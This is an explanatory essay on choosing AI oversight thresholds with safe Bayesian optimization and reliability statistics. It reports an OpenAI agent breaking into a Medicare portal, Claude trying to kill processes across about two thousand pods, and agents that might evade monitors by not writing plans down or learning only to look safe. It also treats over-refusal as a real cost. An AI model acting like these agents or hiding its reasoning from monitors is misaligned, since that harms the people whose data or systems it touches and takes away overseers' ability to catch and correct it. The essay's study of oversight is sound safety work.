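# Tuning AI oversight thresholds without experiencing the failures being guarded against

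## Oversight thresholds and why they cannot be tuned by trial and error

An oversight threshold is the number that determines when the people or programs overseeing an AI system step in. In much of this oversight, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) or a second AI model scores how dangerous a request or an action looks. The developer chooses the minimum score at which the system refuses, an alert goes out, or a person takes over, and has to choose again when the AI system, its users or the classifier changes.

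Engineers usually choose thresholds by trying a few values and seeing which ones fail. This works well for a spam filter, where a bad value means a day of junk mail. With a capable AI system, a bad value can mean that a stranger gets help with a pathogen or that an agent wipes a company's database, so developers want to find a good value without causing such failures first. The same problem arises in robotics and medicine, and most of the mathematics for dealing with it comes from those fields. The best-known approach is safe Bayesian optimization, a family of methods that use a statistical model of past trials to choose the next one and avoid trials that might do harm.

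### Refusal, monitoring and intervention

A *refusal threshold* determines which requests an AI system turns down. Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, has one for biology. When a request looks risky enough, the system falls back to a less capable model, so the stronger one in effect refuses. At launch, Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that they were "still stricter than would be ideal". This strictness affected people with ordinary questions, such as patients trying to interpret lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, announced a change that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Too loose a threshold would be much worse, since a strong model could then give real help to someone planning an attack. That risk is the reason to keep blocking dual-use research,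 which can serve harmful ends as well as good ones. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), virology and toxicology stayed blocked after the update.

One system can have several thresholds. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, describes a defense with a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier version. According to Anthropic, a probe that uses little compute screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The probe therefore escalates at one score and the classifier blocks at another, and changing either score changes what gets through. A *setting* is the threshold value, or combination of values, in force.

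A *monitoring threshold* determines which of an AI system's actions a monitor flags for a person to look at. OpenAI runs a monitor over its internal coding agents. The monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a category and a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers, IT Brief Australia reported. In roughly five months it reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 of them, fewer than one in ten thousand, reached moderate severity and went to people, and none reached the highest level, according to AI News. Many of the 1,000 came from OpenAI's own deliberate attempts to provoke misbehavior. If OpenAI lowered the threshold until 1% of sessions raised an alert, reviewers would face hundreds of thousands of cases, presumably almost all harmless. If it raised the threshold too far, a misbehaving agent would go undetected. By November 2026 OpenAI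 was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

An *intervention threshold* determines when control passes from the AI system to a person. Anthropic has published the numbers for one in its coding agent, Claude Code. In the agent's "auto mode", a classifier checks each action before it runs and blocks those that look destructive. If the agent can make no progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty across a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The loosest choice is to skip permission checks entirely, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says can lead to "dangerous and destructive outcomes". In one internal session at Anthropic, Claude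 tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs) and queued deletions that would have taken down training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

If an intervention threshold is too strict, nobody can start a long task and walk away. It can also make oversight worse. Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Paid testers with nothing of their own at stake may click faster than real users, so the exact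 figures may not carry over. Still, a threshold that sends every action to a person can protect less than one that sends only a few, because the person stops reading.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was an internal one, without the safeguards typical of public models, and was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it hacked the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs, and emailed the responsible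 agency on 10 September.

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct implications as minor. He also called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that can enforce significant penalties, which ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents as a response to the breach.

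No one was tuning a threshold when the breach happened, but suppose a developer had been gradually reducing oversight of an agent with internet access to find out how little it needs. The breach would then be a data point, and a less harmful one than it might have been. No developer could defend that experiment to the Australian government, which never agreed to take part.

The data point would also have come late, since up to 54 days passed before OpenAI had the breach on record. Trial and error depends on discovering each error before the next trial. With a delay that long, a developer who loosened a threshold every Monday because last week's value had done no visible harm could have loosened it eight more times before learning of the first disaster.

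### Staying safe at every step

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, state the problem in a form that carries over to oversight. Their own concern was the control software of a quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft that a bad parameter can crash. Write θ for a setting, f(θ) for its usefulness and g(θ) for its safety margin. The function g is the *safety function*. A setting is safe when g(θ) is zero or more, and the further g falls below zero, the worse the setting breaks the limit. The developer tries settings θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and so on, and wants to

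maximize f(θ) subject to g(θ) ≥ 0,

while keeping

g(θₙ) ≥ 0 for every n ≥ 1.

The second condition makes the problem hard because a setting has to be safe before anyone has measured it. Nobody knows f or g in advance. If the developer knew g, they could simply exclude the unsafe settings. Instead, they learn about g by running a setting and taking a noisy measurement. If there are several limits, each has its own function (g₁, g₂ and so on), and all of them must stay at zero or above. For a robot, one of these functions might be the smallest distance to an obstacle during a run.

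In ordinary constrained optimization, the final answer must respect the limit, but the search may break it along the way. Berkenkamp and colleagues point to a 2014 method by Gelbart and others, in which the constraint is also unknown and the algorithm may evaluate settings that break it. This is sensible for many jobs. An engineer who wants the most accurate speech recognizer that fits in a phone's memory loses an hour by testing one that is too big, and learns something about where the limit lies. When the setting governs oversight, however, too many real violations get through during each trial that breaks the limit, and finding the right setting later does not undo them. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) applies a stricter standard, calling an algorithm safe only if it queries no unsafe input throughout its run.

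Because even the first trial must be safe, the developer needs a *safe seed*, at least one setting known to be safe before tuning begins. The developer may also never reach the best setting, because it might lie beyond a stretch of unsafe ones, where measurements from the near side give no grounds to trust it. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore aim only for the best setting that a developer can reach from the seed through safe trials. If their assumptions about g hold, the whole sequence of trials will be safe with high probability, which is a much stronger guarantee than one that covers only the last setting.

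Keeping f and g separate also matters. In the version of the problem that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, one function measured both performance and safety, and a setting was safe if its performance stayed above a floor. Fiedler and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment where the goal is to maximize the patient's comfort without letting it drop too low. Oversight rarely works like that, because the settings that save the most trouble tend to let the most through.

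### One monitor, one number

An AI agent inside a company's computer systems might edit files, send messages and run programs. A monitor gives each action a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Actions that score θ or more go to a human reviewer, who can stop them, and the rest go ahead. At θ = 0 people review everything, and near θ = 1 they review almost nothing. Usefulness f(θ) is the reviewer time saved, so it rises with θ.

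To estimate the safety margin, the developer mixes *planted test cases* into the live traffic. These are harmless imitations of violations, such as an attempt to send a file of made-up customer records to an outside address. The share of them that gets through is an estimate of r(θ), the share of violations that nobody stops. A violation can get through because it scores below θ and no person sees it, or because a person sees it and approves it:

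r(θ) = P(score < θ) + P(score ≥ θ and the reviewer approves),

where both probabilities refer to violations only. The company tolerates a level of 5%, so

g(θ) = 5% − r(θ).

A setting that lets 3% of violations through has a margin of 2 percentage points, while one that lets 8% through has a margin of −3 points and is unsafe. The second term in r(θ) is easy to forget, but if the reviewers missed as many dangerous commands as Anthropic's testers did (86.4%), even θ = 0 would be far outside the limit.

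Because f rises with θ, the company wants the highest safe setting, and every setting above it is unsafe. A search for the best value therefore converges on the boundary of the unsafe range.

The developer also can't try out a value of θ on the planted test cases alone. They sit among the agent's real actions so that reviewers treat them like real work, and the value in force for them is in force for everything else. Measuring r(0.8) this way means running the company at 0.8, and for as long as the measurement lasts, a real violation with a score of 0.7 goes through without anyone looking at it. Say the agent commits 20 real violations during one trial, and that these slip through at the same rate as the planted ones. At the tolerated level one of them gets past, on average. At a setting where r is 30%, six do. The planted cases did no harm; the real traffic around them did. (Replaying logged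 scores against a new θ avoids this, but it cannot show how reviewers would behave under a different workload.)

### Unsafe settings and failures

A *failure* is a harmful event that the oversight exists to stop. For this company, it is a real violation that goes through. A planted test case that goes through does no harm, so it is not a failure. An *unsafe setting* is one whose risk of failure exceeds the tolerated level, which here means that r(θ) is above 5%. Unsafe settings tend to produce failures, but an unsafe setting may produce none, and a safe setting may still produce some.

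Suppose the developer picks a θ at which 10% of violations get through, twice the tolerated level, and the agent commits five violations in the first week. If each has the same independent chance of getting through, the probability that the oversight stops all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The week will therefore more likely than not end without a missed violation, which encourages the developer to raise θ further, even though the current setting was unsafe and violated the optimization problem's constraint from the start.

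Now suppose that r is 2%, well within the 5% limit, and that the agent commits 50 violations over a year. The probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If one does and real customer records leave the company, managers may blame the threshold even though it met the standard they had set. The failure may be a good reason to measure r again or to ask whether the 5% limit was too high, but it does not show that the setting exceeded the limit. A company that judged thresholds by their failures alone could easily keep the 10% setting and reject the 2% one.

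Real records are even harder to interpret, because people can count only the failures they have discovered. The absence of top-severity alerts from OpenAI's coding monitor is equally consistent with agents that never did anything that serious and with a monitor that would not have recognized it. For weeks after 19 June, a list of the known failures of OpenAI's agents would not have included the Medicare breach.

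## What can be measured while nothing goes wrong

If tuning goes well, the developer sees almost no failures and has to learn where the limit lies from something else. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Before moving to a looser setting, the developer needs to know the safety margin at settings already in use, since only safe settings may run at all.
2. If the developer records only whether a rare failure occurred, almost every entry from a safe setting is a zero.
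3. Settings far inside the limit and settings right at its edge both produce long runs of zeros, so the zeros do not show how near the limit is.
4. The developer therefore needs a *graded signal*, a measurement that can take many values and worsens before failures appear.

Robots often supply one, such as the distance to an obstacle. If it falls from 80 centimeters on one flight to 30 on the next, the engineer can stop changing the controller long before it reaches zero. People who oversee AI systems rarely have such a ruler. They observe whether a catastrophe happened, never how probable it was, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Two earlier algorithms that they discuss do guarantee that a learner satisfies safety constraints unknown at the start, but both assume that it can observe its safety costs. (Their own method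 does without that measurement and asks a mentor for help.)

The third step depends on how rare failures are. Suppose one setting causes a failure once in a million actions and another once in 100,000. After 10,000 actions, the first has a 99% chance of a clean record, and the second still has about a 90% chance even though it is ten times as dangerous.

### What a clean record proves

A clean record does prove something, and the amount is easy to work out. Suppose each of n independent trials fails with probability p. The probability that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

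(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the two figures rise to about 460 and 4.6 million trials.

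The company with the monitor tolerates a 5% miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that its oversight meets that limit, it would need 59 planted test cases in a row with no miss (the exact formula gives slightly fewer than 3/0.05 = 60). The test is short, but most safe settings near the limit would fail it. At a miss rate of 4%, the chance that the oversight stops all 59 is only 9%. Real violations give the company even less evidence. If the agent commits 20 during a trial and the oversight stops every one, the miss rate could still be as high as 13.9%, nearly three times the tolerated level.

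Engineers faced this problem long before anyone oversaw AI agents. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. By the 3/n rule, a single machine would have to run without failure for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, to demonstrate that rate. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate that level of reliability for systems that rely on complex software.

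Even when engineers fix faults as they find them, the testing time needed grows faster than the reliability it demonstrates. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was about 289 units after 40 failures, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but total testing time was 70 times the estimate. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early and are removed, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free running before the fix is weaker evidence about the system after it. Moving a threshold has a similar effect, because even a million uneventful actions at the old value don't test the new one.

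*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet, and there would be about 96 deaths in that time. By December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 96 million miles with passengers, according to CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025). A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about a 35% chance of covering those 96 million miles without a death.

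Critics of this calculation object that it ignores everything known before the first mile. A co-author of one reply explains the objection in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety. According to the message, nobody would put a car on the road without many precautions, so developers should ask how much failure-free driving adds to the confidence they already had. The message still defends the simple calculation as a check on overoptimism, since it shows what the evidence would support even if conditions never changed.

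Prior evidence helps a great deal when failures are fairly common. Suppose earlier tests have made the company 90% sure that a setting's miss rate is 2%, and the only alternative it considers is 10%. If the oversight then stops 20 violations out of 20, Bayes' rule raises the company's confidence in the lower rate to 98%. For the two settings from before, with failure rates of one in a million and one in 100,000, 10,000 clean actions raise confidence in the lower rate only from 90% to 90.8%, so nearly all of the final confidence was there at the start. The reply to Kalra and Paddock is right about how people should reason, but someone still has to obtain the prior evidence, and for rare failures it has to come from a graded signal or from knowledge of how the system works.

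### Near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could have ended in a failure but did not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI systems, had two security near misses in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed its servers and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

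METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also grades each incident involving AI agents on a scale of deceptiveness and a scale of overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended. Scales like these can show that a month was worse than the one before, even if it had no catastrophe.

Near misses and lesser harms are useful because they happen more often. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, roughly 70 times the number of deaths, so the 3/n rule requires about 4 million injury-free miles instead of 275 million death-free ones. CleanTechnica considers Waymo's reduction in serious injuries real, even though Waymo has driven too few miles to judge deaths. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries, however, assumes that the ratio between them is about the same for the software as for people. A car that brakes perfectly in city traffic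 but fails to recognize a stopped truck at highway speed would cause few injuries per death.

The same assumption is harder to meet when the threshold itself changes. Suppose the company with the monitor counts every violation that a reviewer stops as a near miss. As θ rises, reviewers see fewer actions and stop fewer violations. Near θ = 1 they see almost nothing, so the count falls almost to zero while nearly every violation goes through. If the company took the falling count as good news, it would keep raising θ. It would need a count that does not depend on θ, such as the number of violations that pass the monitor and are then stopped by a separate filter on outgoing data.

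Some failures also come without such warning. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software fails when a specific and non-obvious combination of events occurs, not when an identifiable stress grows too large. A program may work perfectly until it receives the one input that crashes it. AI agents seem to be a mixed case. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal had first failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, and anyone who noticed that attempt in time would have had a near miss to act on.

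### Planted test cases

Planted test cases avoid the wait for rare events. If v is the share of the agent's actions that are violations, the share of actions that end in a failure is

v × r(θ).

Suppose one action in 100,000 is a violation (v) and oversight misses 4% of violations (r(θ)). A failure then occurs once in 2.5 million actions, and the company would need 7.5 million actions without a failure to show that the rate is no higher. If the company plants violations itself, it can expect about four misses in every hundred. Each planted case is either caught or missed, but misses are common enough to count, and the share missed is a graded signal.

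Counting them precisely is expensive. The standard error of a share p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. To estimate a 4% miss rate to within one percentage point, the company needs

n = 1.96² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.01² ≈ 1,475 planted cases.

At 50 cases per working day, that takes about six weeks, and the setting also applies to real traffic during that time. If nearly all of the cases reach a reviewer and each takes five minutes, reviewers spend about 120 hours on them. The measured miss rate is then 4%, give or take one point, so the safety margin is between zero and two points, which is barely enough to call the setting safe. If the true miss rate were 4.5%, the company would need to measure it to within half a point, which takes about 6,600 cases. The best setting lies at the limit, so the measurements need more cases as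 the search gets closer to it.

The company could plant more cases per day, but if most of what reviewers see is fake, they may learn to treat every alert as a drill, or may look harder than they otherwise would. In both cases, the measured miss rate no longer reflects how well they oversee real traffic.

The planted cases must also be as hard to catch as real violations, or the estimate won't match the real miss rate. Suppose 80% of them are suspicious file transfers, of which 2% get through, and 20% are attempts to steal passwords, of which 12% get through. The overall miss rate is 4%, and the setting looks safe. If the agent's real violations are split evenly between the two, the true rate is 7%. The company can correct the estimate by reweighting the two miss rates if it knows the real mix. Reweighting can't account for a kind of violation that nobody thought to plant, such as an agent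 splitting a theft into ten harmless-looking steps.

According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. An audit can find violations that no one would have thought to simulate, but only after they have happened.

Even perfect planted cases measure only r(θ). If the developer replaces the agent with one that attempts violations ten times as often, the miss rate stays at 4% but failures become ten times as frequent.

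### The upper tail of suspicion scores

The monitor's scores contain some information about v. Suppose that in an ordinary week of 10,000 actions, 100 score above 0.5, ten above 0.6 and one above 0.7. The next week the counts are 400, 80 and 20. Even if reviewers found no violation in either week, something about the agent or its work has changed, and the developer has reason to leave θ where it is until they know what. Collecting this signal takes almost no extra work, because the monitor already scores every action.

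Monitor scores can guide the choice of threshold only if a higher score goes with a higher chance of a real violation and this relation stays the same over time. A new task can break the relation harmlessly, for instance when the finance team starts sending large files to its auditors and the scores jump. A drop in scores is much worse if the danger hasn't dropped too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. Monitors typically read an agent's reasoning text as well as its actions. If a new version of the agent plans a theft without writing the plan down, its scores may drop, and a developer who relies on them would conclude that there is room to raise the threshold θ.

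A developer can also cause this problem by accident. If training rewards the agent for low suspicion scores, the agent may become safer, or it may only learn to look safer. The developer cannot tell which from the scores alone, and needs another measurement, such as an audit of low-scoring actions, before relying on the scores again.

### From common behavior to rare behavior

A developer can sometimes estimate how close a language model is to a failure from tests in which none occurred. A model can answer the same query in many ways. Each answer either contains instructions for a poison or doesn't, but the probability that the query produces such an answer can be anywhere between 0 and 1. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this the *elicitation probability*. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers or, for one specific harmful answer, compute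 it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

This partly answers Littlewood and Strigini's point that software fails without warning. A query that has drawn a hundred refusals may have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion, which are very different safety margins.

Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score

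ψ = −log(−log p).

They then assume that, far enough out in the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries with a score above ψ falls along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect such a line. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extends the line to the size of the deployment.

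In practice, −log p, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst query, shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose p is one in a million for the worst query in a typical hundred and one in 10,000 for the worst in a thousand. The factor is then 1.5, so the forecast is about one in 470 for the worst query in 10,000 and about one in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A developer who tested a thousand queries and saw only refusals would still have good reason to expect trouble at 100,000.

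To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 from samples of 100 to 1,000, using several versions of Anthropic's Claude. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers also asked a Claude model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many different system prompts, and the forecasts were again more accurate than the simpler method's.

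A factor of ten is a wide margin for setting a threshold, but it is still far better than test results showing no failures, which would not have distinguished a failure rate of one in 10,000 from one in a billion. Jones and colleagues also suggest using the method on live traffic to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk.

The forecasts depend on the deployment's queries coming from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes or attackers adapt, and their largest deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their tests. If someone posts a working trick for getting around a model's refusals and thousands of people copy it, the worst query will be one that the test distribution hardly ever produced, and the fitted line will not apply to it. Loosening a refusal threshold could itself cause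 this, if word spreads that the model has become easier to fool.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic faces the same difficulty when it judges the risk from its models as a whole. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend, and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from it was low as of July. Anthropic had no such catastrophe to count, so it based this conclusion on eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. Another is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The evidence for this claim includes experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, and an alignment assessment of the current models.

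Anthropic lists several ways this could be wrong. Capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, in which case extrapolation from smaller models would fail. Models might also recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behavior in tests weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their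 review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

The doubt about detection matters most for thresholds. If Anthropic's methods would give reassuring results whether risk was low or high, those results are about as informative as a week without a failure. The argument from limited capabilities does not depend on them, but it gets weaker with each more capable model, so a developer who loosened oversight because of it would eventually have to tighten it again.

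Judgments like these are also hard for outsiders to check. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop while they rest on private judgment. In METR's review, seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

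## A starting setting known to be safe

The *safe seed*, the setting or settings known to be safe before tuning starts, has to come from somewhere other than the tuning. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that one exists, and say that in robotics it often comes from a simulation or from knowledge of the machine. Their quadrotor started with two control parameters at −0.4, at which it flew badly but stayed in the air. The range they searched also contained positive values, which would certainly have crashed it.

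The arithmetic shows why the search cannot start from nothing. Most of these methods model g with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for each untried setting. They allow a setting only if its estimate minus b standard deviations is at least zero. Before any data come in, the estimate is usually zero everywhere. With b = 2 and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the lower bound at every setting is

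0 − 2 × 2 = −4 points.

No setting qualifies, so the method never runs or measures one, and its estimate stays at −4 points. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the reason for requiring a seed. If the developer instead set the initial estimate to 5 points, every setting would qualify, including θ = 1, where people review almost nothing.

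The same problem arises in *bandit problems*, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the outcome of the one it picked. According to *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019), no strategy can guarantee safety there without further assumptions, so the learner gets a baseline option whose expected reward has a known lower limit. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) calls a known safe action "absolutely necessary" because the constraint applies from the first round.

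### Candidates for a seed

Candidates for a safe starting setting in AI oversight include refusing every request, sending every action to a person, falling back on a default action such as stopping the agent, and keeping the current setting.

The company can measure the current setting without changing anything, so planted test cases expose nobody to a risk they weren't already running. The test with 59 cases and no misses allowed is too strict for this purpose, since even a setting with a 1% miss rate would fail it 45% of the time. With 200 cases and up to four misses allowed, a setting with a 1% miss rate passes about 95% of the time, and one at the 5% limit passes less than 3% of the time. At 50 cases per working day, the larger test takes four days.

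*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) gives a medical example in which the baseline is a treatment that doctors have long used and whose effectiveness is known. For every patient, the algorithm must choose a therapy whose expected benefit is at least a fixed fraction of the baseline's. This requirement is relative, so a company that copied it could still exceed its absolute limit on missed violations. Suppose the monitor's present setting misses 7% of violations, and the company resolves never to miss more than 1.2 times that rate. The rule permits 8.4%, so the company could follow it for years without ever meeting its own 5% limit. The present setting is a good starting point only if someone has measured its miss rate and found it within the absolute limit.

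The other three candidates rest on the idea that more caution cannot hurt. Each of them has a hard case.

### Where the strictest setting does harm

A chatbot that refuses every request will never help anyone make a poison, but it will also refuse a parent whose child has just swallowed a grandparent's heart tablets. If it receives ten million requests a day and one in 100,000 is that urgent, it refuses 100 such requests a day. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe and that the risks of too much caution are just as real as those of doing harm.

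The optimization problem can account for this with a second safety function, such as the tolerated share of urgent requests refused minus the actual share. "Refuse everything" refuses 100% of urgent requests, so it is unsafe at any tolerance below 100%. The developer could instead count refusals only as lost usefulness, in f. "Refuse everything" would then be safe by definition, and refusing the frightened parent would count the same as refusing someone who wanted a limerick. Measurement can't settle which of the two approaches is right. In practice, a better seed is often a setting that gives limited answers, such as the number of a poison control center and little else.

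Suppose an agent is migrating 100,000 customer records to a new database in batches of 1,000, and deletes each batch from the old database once it has copied it. After batch 40, an intervention threshold trips and halts the agent. The records of 40,000 customers now exist only in the new database, which the company's website does not read yet, so those customers can't use their accounts until someone fixes the problem.

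*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of control methods that switch a machine to a backup policy when trouble looms, counts a state as recoverable if switching to the backup at once would keep the system within its limits throughout and bring it, within a fixed time, to a set of states where the backup can hold it safely. At batch 40, "stop" fails this test. "Copy the 40 batches back, then stop" may pass it, if the website can tolerate the delay. Allowing more time makes more states recoverable, and with no time allowed, the only recoverable states are those where stopping is already harmless. The developer therefore has to check before each deletion that a way back still exists. A default action is safe from some states and harmful from others, so it can serve as a seed only together with a rule about which states the agent may be in and when. Reviewing everything makes the problem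 worse here, because the agent then waits for a person between every copy and every deletion.

*Overloaded reviewers.* At θ = 0 no violation can slip under the threshold, so the miss rate is just the share of violations that reviewers approve. If they catch everything, r(0) is 0% and the margin is the full 5 points. In an ordinary week, however, the agent takes 10,000 actions. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 833 hours, or about 21 people working full time. A team of seven has about 100 seconds per action. Suppose that in their hurry they approve 6% of the violations:

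g(0) = 5% − 6% = −1 point.

A looser setting may be safe even though the strictest one is now unsafe. If the company raises θ until 2% of violations pass without review, the reviewers will have far fewer cases. If they then approve only 1% of the remaining violations, the miss rate is 2% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 3%.

There is good evidence for the mechanism but none for the 6% figure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve every action stop paying close attention. The paid testers' catch rate fell as their sessions went on, which fits this account. Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of those the classifier checked. Users choose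 their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they did.

People also get around strict settings. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, even though those users nominally had the strictest setting available.

The test with 200 planted cases would detect the overloaded team, since a setting with a 6% miss rate passes less than 1% of the time. But if the company is not already at θ = 0, it has to move there to run the test, and doing so may break the limit. The company could first have one reviewer handle a seventh of the traffic at θ = 0. That reviewer would have the same workload as in a full switch, but only that seventh of the traffic would be at risk.

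### What the seed puts within reach

Once tuning begins, the seed determines how far it can go. Both Berkenkamp and colleagues and Sui and colleagues define this by asking which settings a developer could vouch for after measuring g to within ε on a set S of safe settings. They assume a *Lipschitz constant* L, an upper limit on how fast g can change per unit of θ. One step of expansion then gives

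R(S) consists of S and every θ for which some θ′ in S satisfies g(θ′) − ε − L × |θ − θ′| ≥ 0.

Repeating the step until it adds no more settings yields the *safely reachable set*. A seed with margin g(θ′) can establish the safety of settings up to (g(θ′) − ε)/L away from it. If the margin is half a point and the measurement is accurate only to half a point, that distance is zero and the search cannot move beyond the seed. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which deals with mobile networks, describes how an algorithm with a poor seed and cautious exploration may never leave its starting settings. In the bandit problem of *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, the difficulty also depends on how far inside the limit the safe action lies and how much reward it gives up.

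The search also cannot cross an unsafe gap to reach safe settings beyond it. Suppose the company hires an outside firm to read every action when θ is close to 0, and the firm misses 2% of violations. At high values of θ, three in-house specialists read only the hundred or so most suspicious actions a week, and the overall miss rate is 3%. At values in between, the company no longer uses the outside firm, the specialists get two thousand alerts a week, and 9% of violations get through. A developer who starts near 0 will stop at the edge of the gap and never find out that the high values are safe, even though they save far more reviewer time. A developer whose company happened to start at a high value can use that range from the first day.

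A better algorithm would not remove this limitation. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) do without the Lipschitz constant and choose each trial for what it reveals about safety, but they too aim only for the best setting reachable from the seed. They write that finding the best setting overall is in general impossible without trying an unsafe one.

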